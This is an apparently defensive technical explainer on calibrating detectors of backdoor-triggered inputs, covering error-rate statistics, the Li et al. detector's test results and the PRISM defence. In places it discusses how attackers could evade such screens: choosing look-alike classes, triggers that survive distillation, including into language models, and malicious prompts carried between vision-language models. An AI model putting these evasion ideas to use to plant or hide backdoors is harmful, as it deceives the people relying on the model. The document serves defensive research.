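The FRR is thus the left tail of the intra-class distribution, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the right tail of the inter-class distribution. The defender chooses an acceptable value for one rate, which determines the threshold and the other rate. If the two distributions do not overlap, a threshold between them gives an estimate of zero for both rates.

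The FAR is the less certain of the two estimates. It treats a triggered input as an ordinary picture from another class, which is reasonable if the reference model doesn't react to the trigger and the trigger covers little of the picture. It also averages over randomly chosen classes, so it is too low when an attacker picks two classes that look alike.

To find the tails, Li and colleagues fit a log-gamma curve to the intra-class scores and a gamma curve to the inter-class scores. They also describe a simpler ranking method, which performed about as well on faces. For an FRR of 5%, the defender takes the 50th smallest of the 1,000 intra-class scores as the threshold. The preprint has "inter-class" here instead of "intra-class", apparently by mistake, because the 50th smallest inter-class score would be so low that about 95% of triggered inputs would pass.

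The ranking method has the advantage of assuming no particular shape for the distribution. If the 1,000 scores and the score of a new clean input are independent draws from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Fifty of those places lie below the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 50/1,001, just under 5%. A fitted curve can give a smoother estimate far out in the tail, but only if the real scores follow the curve there.

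Other detectors set their thresholds differently. Jebreel and colleagues use the standard deviation of clean scores, and some detectors adjust the threshold while they run.

### One threshold or many

A threshold can be global, with one value for all classes, or per-class, calibrated on one class alone. A global threshold is suitable when all classes matter equally, or when some have too few samples for their own threshold. Calibrating it on only some of the classes saves time when there are many, and Li and colleagues got comparable results using 40 of their 79 people instead of all of them.

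A global threshold has a drawback because images resemble each other more in some classes than in others. Suppose one employee's photographs usually score around 0.8 against each other and another's around 0.5, because the second employee keeps changing hairstyle. A global threshold has to be well below 0.5 to avoid stopping the second employee all the time. An attacker impersonating the first employee then needs a score of only, say, 0.4, which is far below any score that employee's genuine photographs get.

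The thresholds for FaceScrub, the collection of celebrity photographs, show the size of this effect. With the Tanimoto coefficient, comparison sets of three and a preset FRR of 0.5%, the per-class thresholds for six people were between 0.29 and 0.52. The global thresholds for the same preset FRR were only 0.15 and 0.11. Li and colleagues therefore recommend per-class thresholds for sensitive classes such as the administrator.

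The researchers tested two triggers and set a global threshold for each, 0.15 and 0.11. Calibration uses only clean samples, so the trigger should not affect the threshold, and the gap probably comes from repeating the random draws. At an FRR of 0.5%, only five of 1,000 scores lie below the threshold, so a few unusual photographs can move it a lot. The FAR was nearly three times as high with the lower threshold, although part of that difference may come from the triggers.

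### Why 1,000 draws are not 1,000 samples

A per-class threshold is more exposed to this kind of chance variation because the draws reuse the same few images. Eleven images form only 55 pairs, and all 1,000 intra-class scores are averages of those 55 similarities. Each image is tested in about 91 of the 1,000 rounds. If one image scores much lower than the rest, the ten lowest scores will almost certainly all come from it, and a threshold for an FRR of 1% will depend on that image alone.

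Running more rounds gives more precise results for these 11 images, but no new information about the photographs the door camera will take next month. Even a direct test with 11 new photographs would not establish much, because a detector with a true FRR of 20% would still have about a 9% chance (0.8¹¹) of passing all 11.

One result from Li and colleagues fits this explanation. For the actor Gerard Butler, a threshold set for an FRR of 2% gave 5.1% in the test. They attribute such differences to the number of test rounds, which was 1,000. But at a rate of 2%, 1,000 independent rounds would produce about 20 false alarms, give or take four or five, and the test produced 51. The small number of different photographs is a more likely reason, since the clean set averaged about 28 per person and the test set about 57.

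This is less of a problem for a global threshold, because its 1,000 rounds can use 1,000 different images. The images are still not fully independent if many of them show the same person or come from the same photo session. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a backdoor detector for AI agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. Screenshots of one app resemble each other, so the paper never uses the same app in both the calibration data and the test data. For faces, the equivalent is to keep all pictures from one photo session together when dividing the data.

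### Several attempts per person

A door camera can let people try more than once. Suppose it admits anyone who passes the screen at least once in m attempts, and the attempts are independent. An honest employee stays outside only if the screen rejects every attempt, which has a probability of FRR multiplied by itself m times. An attacker stays outside only if the screen catches every attempt, which has a probability of (1 − FAR)ᵐ. The error rates after m attempts are therefore

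FRRₘ = FRRᵐ and FARₘ = 1 − (1 − FAR)ᵐ.

With an FRR of 20% and three attempts, FRRₘ is 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%. The defender can therefore set a strict threshold that would reject too many clean inputs if only one attempt were allowed. The FAR grows to roughly m times its original value, but a strict threshold makes that original value very small. For example, three attempts raise an FAR of 0.1% to about 0.3%.

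Li and colleagues tried this on five kinds of animals with a preset FRR of 20%. After three attempts, the measured FRR was between 0.9% and 2.5%. The formula predicted between 1.0% and 1.6%, based on the actual FRR for a single attempt. The measured FRR was higher than predicted for four of the five animals, but the agreement is fairly good.

Three attempts by the same employee are much less independent than three random pictures of elephants. Someone with a new beard will probably fail all three. Suppose the FRR is 20% because the screen always rejects one employee in ten and rejects the others 11% of the time. After three attempts, the FRR will be about 10%, not the 0.8% it would be if the attempts were independent, because extra attempts don't help the people the screen always rejects. If a car photographs the same traffic sign three times within a second, the photos may be so similar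 that the second and third add almost nothing.

Dependence also makes retrying less useful to an attacker, so the formula tends to overstate the FAR after several attempts. However, the attacker can reduce the dependence by turning to another angle or moving the glasses.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, put the choice of threshold on a firmer mathematical footing. They treat detection as a statistical test between two hypotheses about an input X:

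H₀: T(X) has the same distribution as T(S), where S is a clean input.

H₁: T(X) does not have that distribution.

T(X) is whatever the defender computes from the input X, such as its feature vector or the model's prediction. A scoring function turns T(X) into a single number, and the detector flags the input if that number is above a threshold. The detector described here fits this scheme if T(X) is the predicted class together with the reference model's features, and the score is the negative of the average similarity.

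H₁ is simply the hypothesis that the input is not clean, because the defender does not know what a triggered input looks like. The defender can therefore prove a limit on the false positive rate, which depends only on clean inputs, but cannot prove one on the share of triggered inputs that the detector will catch.

The limit comes from comparing two curves. For each possible threshold, one curve gives the share of all clean inputs that would score below it, and the other gives the same share for the n samples in the clean set. The defender knows only the second curve. By a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the two curves differ nowhere by more than

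ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided the n scores are independent draws from the distribution of clean inputs. To keep the false positive rate below α, the defender adds ε as a safety margin and chooses the threshold so that a share of 1 − α + ε of the clean scores lies below it. The true share is then at least 1 − α, even if the second curve is too high by the full margin.

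The margin is large when the clean set is small. Xian and colleagues use 1,000 clean samples by default. If the defender accepts a 5% risk that the guarantee fails (δ = 0.05), the margin ε is about 0.043. To guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%, the defender must then set the threshold high enough that only seven of the 1,000 clean samples exceed it. The defender can't guarantee a rate of 1% with this many samples, because the margin alone is more than four times as large. Reducing the margin to 1% would take about 18,400 samples.

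The ranking method needs far fewer samples because its guarantee is weaker. Its false alarm rate is correct on average over all the clean sets the defender might have drawn, but it can be wrong for the set the defender has. With 100 independent scores and the lowest of them as the threshold, the FRR averages about 1%, but it will be 3% or more for one clean set in twenty. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction, and Xian and colleagues took their framework from it. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) applies it to backdoors in models trained on pairs of images and captions.

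The difference between the two guarantees also appears in experiments. Kou and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 1% and repeated their experiment with 20 random splits of the data. The rate over all splits was between 0.6% and 0.8%, but it was 2.3% in the worst split. They needed about 400 clean samples for good results at a target of 1%. At 0.5%, the threshold depended on only one or two scores, and they made no claim for that target.

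Both guarantees require independent scores, or at least scores whose order carries no information, and the 1,000 draws from a small class do not meet this condition. Both also fail if the light or the camera changes, because clean inputs then no longer come from the same distribution as the clean set. A limit on the overall FRR does not guarantee the same limit for each class. For example, an overall FRR of 1% could mean that one employee in a hundred can never get in.

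Xian and colleagues also derive the detection rule that catches the largest possible share of triggered inputs at a given false positive rate. They have to assume that clean data follow a normal distribution, that the model is a linear classifier, and that the trigger adds the same vector to every input. The defender must also know this vector's magnitude. Under these assumptions, the most effective trigger pushes inputs straight across the boundary between the classes. The defender can compute this trigger from the model's weights and then calculate how many times more likely any input is with the trigger than without. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test does better than a threshold on this ratio.

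Real image classifiers are not linear, and a warp or a pair of glasses does not add the same numbers to every picture. An attacker can also choose a trigger that is slightly less effective but harder to detect. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as a source of ideas. It led Xian and colleagues to a practical score that does not depend on its assumptions. The score measures how far an input's features in the suspect model lie from those of the clean samples. The limit on false positives is more widely useful because it holds for any scoring function, including the average similarity, as long as the clean scores are independent.

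### When triggered inputs are rare

In the earlier example of ten attackers among 10,000 people at the door, about one alarm in eleven was real. Triggered inputs may be much rarer in a large system. Suppose one million inputs include 100 triggered ones, and the detector has an FRR of 1% and an FAR of 2%. It catches 98 of the 100 triggered inputs, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, or 9,999. Only about 1% of its 10,097 alarms are real.

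In general, if a share π of all inputs is triggered, the share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − FAR) / [ π(1 − FAR) + (1 − π)FRR ].

Lowering the FAR hardly helps when π is this small. A FAR of zero would give 100 real alarms instead of 98, with the same 9,999 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the FRR would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one clean input in 10,000. Setting such a threshold takes more than 10,000 independent clean samples with the ranking method, and would take nearly 200 million with the stricter guarantee from Xian and colleagues.

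Whether false alarms matter depends on how much work each one causes. At a door, an alarm may only require someone to take off their glasses and try again. But if a security officer has to investigate every alarm, and there are 100 false ones for every real one, the officer will soon ignore them.

A second check could reduce the number of false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and were independent of it, about 100 false alarms and 96 real ones would remain. But a second comparison of the same kind is unlikely to be independent, because false alarms tend to come from unusual clean inputs, which will look just as unusual the second time. Kou and colleagues' detector examines in detail only the most unusual 5% or so of clean screenshots, and it flags about one in seven of those. A second check therefore works better if it uses different evidence. For example, a guard could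 compare the person at the door with the photograph on file.

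## What the tests of the original detector showed

In their 2021 preprint, Li and colleagues tested the detector on images of faces, traffic signs and animals. The face images came from FaceScrub and the animal images from Animals_10, which covers ten common kinds of animal. The reference models were ready-made networks trained on other data. One was ResNet50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers.

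| Task | Reference model | Clean set |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people in FaceScrub | FaceNet, a face-recognition network | 2,173 photographs of 79 people |
| Reading Chinese traffic signs | A network trained on German traffic signs | 1,838 pictures of 57 signs |
| Recognising animals in Animals_10 | ResNet50, trained on ImageNet | 7,848 pictures of ten kinds of animals |

The reference models suit their tasks to different degrees. FaceNet was trained to tell individual people apart, which is exactly what the detector needs at a door. The German network's features capture what traffic signs look like in general, though its training data lacked many of the Chinese signs. ImageNet includes many animals, but its 1,000 classes divide them differently from Animals_10.

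The tests used two patches as triggers. The preprint does not report training any backdoored models. It assumes that a backdoored model would assign every triggered input to the target class, so the tests measure how well the reference model detects that a patched picture does not belong to that class.

### Faces

With one global threshold and a preset false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, the false acceptance rate (FAR) for faces was about 2%. It rose sharply at a preset FRR of 0.5%.

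| Preset FRR | FAR with one patch | FAR with the other patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 5.8% | 15.8% |

The lower setting wrongly flags five fewer honest employees in every thousand, but it lets in about 40 more attackers per thousand with one patch and more than 130 more with the other. At a FAR of 15.8%, an attacker with three independent attempts would get in about 40% of the time. A company would prefer that setting only if it considered false alarms a very serious problem.

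The FAR rises more steeply than a simple model would predict. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs both followed normal distributions with the same spread, an FRR of 1% and a FAR of 2% would put the two averages about 4.4 standard deviations apart. Halving the FRR would then raise the FAR to only 3% or 4%. The steeper rise probably occurs because a few clean photographs score far below the rest. A threshold low enough to accept nearly all clean photographs also accepts many pictures of the wrong person.

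Even in the better results, the FAR is well above the 0 to 0.1% found when comparing similarity measures on the same dataset, so that range should not be taken as the detector's usual error rate. Per-class thresholds should lower the FAR, since those for the six people tested were much higher than the global thresholds.

FaceScrub may also be an easy test because it consists of celebrities, and many face-recognition networks are trained on large collections of celebrity photographs. If the reference model was trained on photographs of some of the same people, it would probably tell them apart better than it would the employees of an ordinary company.

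### Traffic signs

At a preset FRR of 5%, the overall FAR for traffic signs was between 1.6% and 4.4%. But the FRR for individual signs went as high as 22.4%, so a car would reject more than one in five genuine signs of that kind. This may be partly because each sign had few clean pictures, about 32 on average.

When the researchers cropped the pictures more tightly, the FAR for one sign rose to 29.3%. The background may have helped the detector before. Pictures of the same sign may share the same road or sky, which makes them more similar to each other than to pictures of other signs. Without the background, two different round signs with red borders look more alike. If so, the detector would do worse on a road where every sign stands in front of the same trees. Cropping should therefore also be the same during calibration and in use.

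### Why dogs were harder than elephants

The FAR was 1.2% for elephants but 23.5% for dogs. An attacker whose backdoor makes the model label other animals as dogs would therefore get past the detector almost one time in four.

The detector works only if pictures of the same class are more similar to each other than to pictures of other classes, and dogs meet this condition poorly. Elephants mostly have the same shape and colour, but a chihuahua and a Great Dane share much less, so a clean picture of a chihuahua may get a low score if the comparison set contains three large dogs. To avoid rejecting it, the defender has to lower the threshold for the whole class. Some cats or sheep with a trigger will then score high enough to pass as dogs.

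The choice of reference model may have made this worse. ImageNet has about 120 classes for dog breeds but only a few for elephants. A network trained on it learns to produce different features for a poodle and a beagle, but the detector needs similar features for all dogs.

The simple model with two normal distributions shows how quickly performance declines as the classes move closer together. Let g be the distance between the average clean score and the average triggered score, in standard deviations. The threshold lies z standard deviations below the average clean score, where z is about 1.64 for an FRR of 5% and 2.33 for an FRR of 1%. Then

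FAR = 1 − Φ(g − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean.

| Distance g | FAR at an FRR of 5% | FAR at an FRR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 63% |

With a distance of 5, the choice of threshold hardly matters. With a distance of 2, no threshold gives acceptable results, because the detector misses most triggered inputs at an FRR of 1% and more than a third even at an FRR of 5%. Real scores do not follow these curves exactly, as the results for faces show, but the general pattern should hold.

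In the test with repeated attempts, Li and colleagues set the FRR at 20% for animals, whereas they reported good results with 1% and 5% for faces and signs. The need for such a strict threshold for animals also suggests that the animal classes overlap. Larger comparison sets would help only to a limited extent, because a chihuahua is still unusual among twenty other dogs.

### Checking the classes beforehand

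A user can check whether classes overlap before using the detector. The check needs only the clean set and the reference model, because the intra-class and inter-class scores that determine the threshold also show how far apart the classes are.

It is best to run this check separately for each pair of classes, because an average over all pairs can hide a few that are very weak. With 79 people, an attacker can choose from 79 × 78 = 6,162 combinations of source and target class. Suppose the administrator has a brother in the company whose photographs pass as the administrator's 80% of the time. He is one of 78 possible source classes for that target, so he adds only about one percentage point to the administrator's average FAR. But an attacker who knows about the resemblance can plant a backdoor for him alone.

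The clean set of faces has about 2.4 million pairs of photographs, which a computer can compare quickly once the reference model has computed the feature vectors. For each combination of source and target class, the defender then estimates how often pictures of the source class would pass as the target class at the chosen threshold. These estimates are rough, since each person has only about 28 photographs, but they should reveal which combinations have the highest rates.

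If some pairs overlap, the defender can try another reference model or set stricter thresholds for the most sensitive classes. The defender can also split a very varied class into groups. For example, they could sort the clean pictures of dogs by similar breeds, compare each input with every group and keep the highest score. A picture of a chihuahua then needs to match only those of other small dogs. But a triggered picture also gets several chances to match, so the defender has to recalibrate the threshold for the new score.

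The detector needs a reference model whose features separate roughly the same classes as the suspect model. A general-purpose network may not do this for fine-grained classes, such as species of birds or models of cars. For example, it may produce nearly the same features for two similar sparrows. Faces are about as fine-grained as classes get, but the detector did better on them than on dogs because FaceNet had learned to distinguish people. For a specialised task, such as telling apart defects in a factory's products, nobody may have published a suitable network. The user could train one, but one of the detector's main attractions is that it does not require this expertise.

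### What the simulated attacks leave out

When measuring the FAR, it is reasonable to assume that every triggered input reaches the target class, since failed attacks do no harm. The assumption also makes it unnecessary to train a backdoored model for each combination of trigger and target class.

However, it hides two possible problems. Without a suspect model, the measured FRR leaves out the false alarms that ordinary misclassifications cause. The backdoored face-recognition models of Chen and colleagues were at least 97.5% accurate on ordinary faces. If the screen flagged their mistakes as reliably as it flags triggered inputs, an FRR of 1% would rise to about 3.4% for the least accurate model. For a traffic-sign model with 89.3% accuracy, as Gu and colleagues measured, an FRR of 5% would rise to nearly 15%. The real increase would probably be a little smaller, because models tend to confuse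 classes that look alike, and the screen is more likely to accept those mistakes.

The other problem is that successful triggered inputs may not be a random sample. The real sunglasses, for example, worked much better for some people than for others. If a trigger works best on people who already look somewhat like the target, successful attackers will also get higher similarity scores than the average across everyone, and the true FAR will be higher than the simulated one. A test with real backdoored models could check this by measuring the FAR only on triggered inputs that the model puts in the target class.

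The choice of comparison classes also favoured the detector in the test with animals. For four-legged animals, Li and colleagues drew the inter-class samples from only six of the nine other classes in Animals_10. The three left out were presumably other four-legged animals, which are most likely to be confused with the class under test. The FAR of 23.5% for dogs may therefore be too low. If half of the triggered pictures from the three missing classes passed as dogs, the average over all nine would be about 32%. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would choose one of those three as the source class.

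### Triggers the tests did not include

The tests used two patch triggers, each of which changes only one part of a picture. They therefore provide little evidence about how the detector handles triggers that work differently, although its procedure gives some basis for guessing.

A warped image still shows the same face or sign, so the reference model should produce nearly the same features as for the original, and warping will probably have little effect on the score. The effect of blended triggers is harder to predict because they alter every pixel. Random noise or a cartoon figure doesn't particularly resemble the target class, but an attacker could instead blend in a faint photograph of the administrator, which might move the features of the intern's picture toward those of the administrator's clean photographs and raise the score.

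The calibration may not hold for large triggers, because a picture half covered by a trigger is no longer an ordinary picture of another class. In many cases this should help the detector, because the picture will also look unlike the clean samples of the target class. The exception is a large trigger that resembles the target class, such as a picture of a dog held in front of a cat.

Source-specific triggers are an especially important gap in the tests, since this detector was developed partly because other defences failed against them. A simulation without a backdoored model cannot distinguish a source-specific backdoor from one that works for every class. A picture of an intern with a patch on it is the same whether the backdoor works for everyone or only for the night shift, and the test compares it with the same samples. The argument that the detector should catch both kinds equally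 well is sound but incomplete, because a source-specific attacker picks the source class deliberately. The relevant error rate is therefore the one for the attacker's chosen combination of classes, not the average.

An adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack to evade it, could also exploit all of this at once. For example, the attacker could choose two similar classes and search for a trigger that makes one class's features resemble the other's in several public networks. Keeping the choice of reference model private makes this harder, but the tests used two fixed patches, so they don't measure how much harder.

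### Comparison with other evaluations

Narrow tests are common in this field. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Most used three datasets and between one and five attacks, usually with simple, visible triggers. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The review did not cover journals, so it does not include the detector from Li and colleagues.

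By these standards, the 2021 tests have some strengths. They included faces and traffic signs, which are closer to real uses than CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. More than 73% of the defences in the review were tested on one of those two datasets. Li and colleagues also measured how long the defence takes to run, which only about 5% of the papers reported. Abad and colleagues also recommend reporting how a defence affects a model without a backdoor. For a screen of this kind, the FRR largely measures this effect, because the screen never changes the model.

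The small number of triggers tested is a more serious weakness, because a defence that stops one attack may fail against another. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences and five attacks. On CIFAR-100, a harder, 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, two defences reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of simple triggers to 1% or less. A clean-label attack called Narcissus was much harder to stop, and the defences that suppressed it most strongly also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images to below 10%. One defence that worked against a difficult attack still left an ordinary BadNets patch with an ASR of 93.8%.

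None of these 15 defences compares an input with clean samples of its predicted class, and most search for traces of the backdoor in the training data or the model. A detector that checks only whether the prediction fits the picture is less likely to depend on the kind of trigger, so the experiments do not show that it would fail against triggers other than patches. They show only that good results with patches are a poor basis for assuming that a defence will handle other triggers.

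Abad and colleagues also recommend repeating every experiment, because chance can have a large effect. They ran one attack ten times against each defence, and the ASR varied considerably for more than half of the defences. For the faces, repeating the calibration with different clean photographs would show how much of the difference between 5.8% and 15.8% came from chance variation in the thresholds rather than from the patches.

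In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, which has a broader evaluation, Li and colleagues report low false acceptance and false rejection rates on four tasks against "different types of backdoor attacks". The abstract gives no figures and does not name the attacks, so it does not show whether the rates for classes such as dogs improved. Tests of the wider approach have since become more varied. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested another detector that uses an independent reference model against 11 attacks, including blended, warped and sample-specific triggers.

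## An independent reference model

The detector works only if the trigger does not affect the reference model. Li and colleagues expect this to hold for almost any model from another source, because a trigger works only on a model that has learned to respond to it. They consider this non-transferability a weakness of every backdoor attack known at the time.

Adversarial examples often transfer between models because they exploit features learned from ordinary training data, and networks trained for similar tasks learn many of the same features. In an attack by Turner and colleagues, some of the poisoned training images contain both a trigger and adversarial noise. The noise is calculated on an independently trained model and makes the images' real content harder to recognise. It has to work on a model the attacker has never seen, while the trigger works only after that model has learned it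 from the poisoned images.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, calls triggers "model-agnostic", meaning that the same trigger can work in any poisoned model, whatever its architecture. The trigger should not work in a reference model that hasn't learned from the poisoned data, but using a different architecture offers no protection if the reference model's trainer used that same data.

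The argument also wrongly assumes that every backdoor requires tampering. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models that nobody had poisoned and found 315 "natural backdoors", fixed changes to the input that reliably produce a chosen wrong class. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an ordinary image classifier assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the target class. A screen can still catch such a trigger if the reference model doesn't have the same weakness. But Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, so two unpoisoned models trained on the same public dataset may well share some. This is another reason to choose a reference model trained on different data.

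### Separate supply chains

Two models are independent here if no attacker could have planted the same backdoor in both. Models downloaded from different websites can still share a backdoor if they were trained on the same poisoned dataset or adapted from the same base model. For example, the backdoored traffic-sign model of Gu and colleagues kept part of its backdoor after retraining on Swedish signs.

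Distillation can also link the reference model to the suspect model, though less obviously. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually to get a smaller and faster model. A company might make its reference model this way, using the suspect model as the teacher. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) explains that an ordinary backdoor may not survive distillation, because the student learns from the teacher's answers to clean images, which almost never contain the trigger. The paper therefore looks for triggers that clean images already contain. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) does something similar for language models, building triggers from several words chosen with a likely distillation dataset in mind. The students had high attack success rates (ASRs), and the backdoor generally carried over even when the developer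 used a different dataset.

An add-on to a model can also carry a backdoor. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies medical image models that can compare a picture with a sentence. Users often adapt such models by learning a "prompt", a short list of numbers that goes in front of each class name, without changing the network itself. The attack trains a malicious prompt together with a faint noise trigger. When the researchers moved both from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, the attack was less than ten percentage points weaker than one made directly for BioMedCLIP. The loss was much larger in the opposite direction, and between two models for tissue images it depended on the dataset.

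BioMedCLIP's weights were clean in this test, so even a clean network can react to a trigger if the defender attaches a malicious prompt to it. The defender can avoid this by writing the class descriptions by hand. A detector that compares images only with other images is less exposed to this attack, since the prompt affects only the text embeddings.

### Triggers with a meaning of their own

An independent model's output still depends on what a picture shows. If a Post-it note covers the whole stop sign, no network can find the sign's features. A trigger can also have a meaning that every model learns. Unlike glasses, a large printed photograph of the administrator's face identifies a particular person.

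Xu and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by blending content from the target class into other images. They compared a backdoored model with a clean model that had never learned the trigger.

| Share of target-class content in the picture | ASR in the backdoored model | Same measure in the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.0% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 60.9% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 80.1% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 89.5% | 13.7% |
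| 50% | 94.8% | 33.6% |

The trigger mostly fails to transfer to the clean model at shares up to about 30%. At 50%, the clean model also assigns a third of the pictures to the target class, because half of each picture really does show that class. The researchers therefore exclude shares of 40% or more from their definition of a backdoor. The definition is reasonable, but an attacker could still use a share that high.

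The reference model must also distinguish the source class from the target class. If a trigger makes the backdoored model classify one speed limit sign as another, a reference model that hardly distinguishes the two signs won't help detect it, even if it is fully independent.

### Replacing the clean set with a vision-language model

PRISM (Xu et al., ICML 2026) uses an independent reference model but needs no stored clean samples. The reference model is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and their captions. The default is CLIP, which turns images and sentences into vectors, so it can measure how well a sentence fits an image.

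PRISM describes each class in a short phrase, such as "a photo of a frog" or "a close up photo of a 'stop' traffic sign", and uses the phrase's vector as the text anchor of the class. The anchor for stop signs captures what they look like in general, but not how they look through a particular camera. PRISM therefore also keeps a prototype for each class, the average image vector of earlier inputs it accepted as members of that class.

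For an input with the image vector z, the score for class k combines the two:

S_k = λ · sim(z, c_k) + (1 − λ) · sim(z, t_k),

where c_k is the prototype, t_k is the text anchor and sim is cosine similarity. The weight λ is 0.5 by default, so both parts count equally. An appendix to the paper attaches λ to the text part instead, which makes no difference at this value.

PRISM can also use models that generate text. The text score is then the log probability that the model's answer begins with the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the class name. Two labels with the same first token, such as two speed limits, would get the same text score, so only the prototypes could separate them.

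### The margin over the best rival

PRISM next compares the score of the class that the suspect model predicted, ŷ, with the highest score among all other classes:

Δ = exp( S_ŷ − max S_i ), with the maximum taken over all i ≠ ŷ.

This margin is 1 if the reference model gives the predicted class and its best rival the same score. It is above 1 if the predicted class scores higher, and approaches zero as the rival's lead grows. Suppose the suspect model classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. If the reference model gives "stop" a score of 3 and "speed limit" a score of 1, on an arbitrary scale, the margin is e^-2, or about 0.14. For a clean speed-limit sign, if "speed limit" scores 3 and its best rival scores 1.5, the margin is e^1.5, or about 4.5.

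The similarity score of Li and colleagues, by contrast, depends only on the predicted class. Subtracting the similarity to the closest other class should help with poor images. A sign photographed in fog may look unlike every class, so its similarity to the right class is low, but its similarity to the other classes falls too, and the margin changes less. However, when two classes look alike, even clean inputs from them have small margins.

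PRISM therefore sets a separate threshold for every class, based on the margins of earlier inputs:

τ_k = μ_k + [ ζ + (γ_k/6)(ζ² − 1) ] · σ_k.

Here μ_k, σ_k and γ_k are the average, standard deviation and skewness of the margins for class k. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is. PRISM accepts the prediction if Δ is above τ_k. With the default ζ = −2, the expression in square brackets is −2 + γ_k/2. If the distribution is symmetric, γ_k is zero and the threshold is two standard deviations below the average.

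The distribution of margins is often far from symmetrical, because margins can't fall below zero but can be very high. Suppose the average is 2, the standard deviation 1.2 and the skewness 1.4. The correction raises the threshold from 2 − 2 · 1.2 = −0.4, at which PRISM would accept every input, to 2 − 1.3 · 1.2 = 0.44. A negative skewness means a long tail of low margins, and the correction lowers the threshold so that PRISM doesn't reject the clean inputs in that tail.

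The correction, the Cornish-Fisher expansion, is an approximation that works best when skewness is moderate. When γ_k exceeds 4, the threshold lies above the average margin, and PRISM would reject most clean inputs of that class. PRISM limits γ_k to between −10 and 10, so this can still happen.

When PRISM rejects a prediction, it outputs the reference model's answer instead of blocking the input, so a false alarm is harmless if the reference model is right.

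### Learning only from accepted inputs

The averages and prototypes come from the stream of inputs that the deployed system receives, which may include triggered ones. PRISM therefore updates them only with inputs it has accepted. If m new inputs of class k pass, the prototype becomes

c_k ← normalise[ (N_k · c_k + z₁ + … + z_m) / (N_k + m) ],

where N_k is the number of inputs accepted before and "normalise" scales the result to length 1. PRISM also keeps running sums of the margins, their squares and their cubes, which are enough to calculate μ_k, σ_k and γ_k without storing any pictures.

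Every accepted input has the same weight in the average, however old it is. After 1,000 inputs, a new one contributes only about a thousandth of the average, so an attacker who gets a few triggered inputs past the check can hardly change it. For the same reason, PRISM will be slow to adjust after a real change, such as a new camera.

PRISM is most vulnerable at the start, when it has no reliable averages yet. It begins with one batch of unlabelled images, 256 by default, and phases in the skewness correction over roughly the first 100 inputs. The text anchors need no images, so they can reject triggered inputs from the beginning. In a test where the whole first batch and half of the later stream were poisoned, the highest ASR among four attacks was 10.9%, compared with 8.0% after a clean start. PRISM also kept the ASR below 20% when triggered inputs made up more than 90% of the stream.

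However, the threshold gradually rises, as it does with any recalibration on accepted inputs alone. If clean margins followed a normal distribution, the first threshold would reject about 2.3% of clean inputs. The remaining inputs would have a higher average margin, a smaller spread and a slight positive skewness, all of which raise the next threshold. Repeating the calculation gives an eventual false rejection rate (FRR) of about 9%.

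### PRISM's results

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues tested PRISM against 11 attacks, including clean-label and clean-image ones. PRISM reduced the average ASR from 96.4% to 0.8% and raised the average clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%. The highest ASR with PRISM was 4.4%, for the clean-image attack that the same group had developed.

The ASR was zero for seven of the 11 attacks. The other rates are all multiples of about 1.1%, which would fit a test with about 90 triggered images per attack. If the test was that small, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The conclusion that PRISM stops nearly all of these attacks would still hold, but small differences between the attacks' rates mean little.

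Results for the same 11 attacks varied more on other datasets, including Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes) and GTSRB (a collection of German traffic sign images). The FRR counts only clean images that the suspect model classified correctly.

| Dataset | Average ASR with PRISM | Change in clean accuracy (percentage points) | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | +1.2 | 5.8% |
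| CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | +2.0 | 10.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | +3.3 | 13.8% |
| MNIST | 4.4% | −1.2 | 3.7% |
| GTSRB | 3.6% | −4.5 | 6.8% |

The FRR is well above 2.3% in every case, perhaps partly because the threshold rises gradually. Clean accuracy still increased on the first three datasets because CLIP often correctly classified the clean images that PRISM rejected and also corrected some of the suspect model's mistakes. CLIP was much less accurate on traffic signs, where clean accuracy fell from about 98% to 93.4%. PRISM stopped most attacks there but roughly tripled the number of misread clean signs, which a carmaker might not accept.

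Across different target classes on GTSRB, the average ASR ranged from 0.4% to 3.1%, with no clear difference between common and rare signs. But each average covers many source classes, so it could again hide a higher ASR for a particular source-target pair, such as two speed limit signs.

The broadest test covered 17 datasets with three attacks each. The attack success rate averaged 1.3% to 1.5%, depending on the attack, and never exceeded 6.7%. PRISM also kept the rate below 10% with five other vision-language models in place of CLIP. With CLIP, it took 12.5 milliseconds per image on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor.

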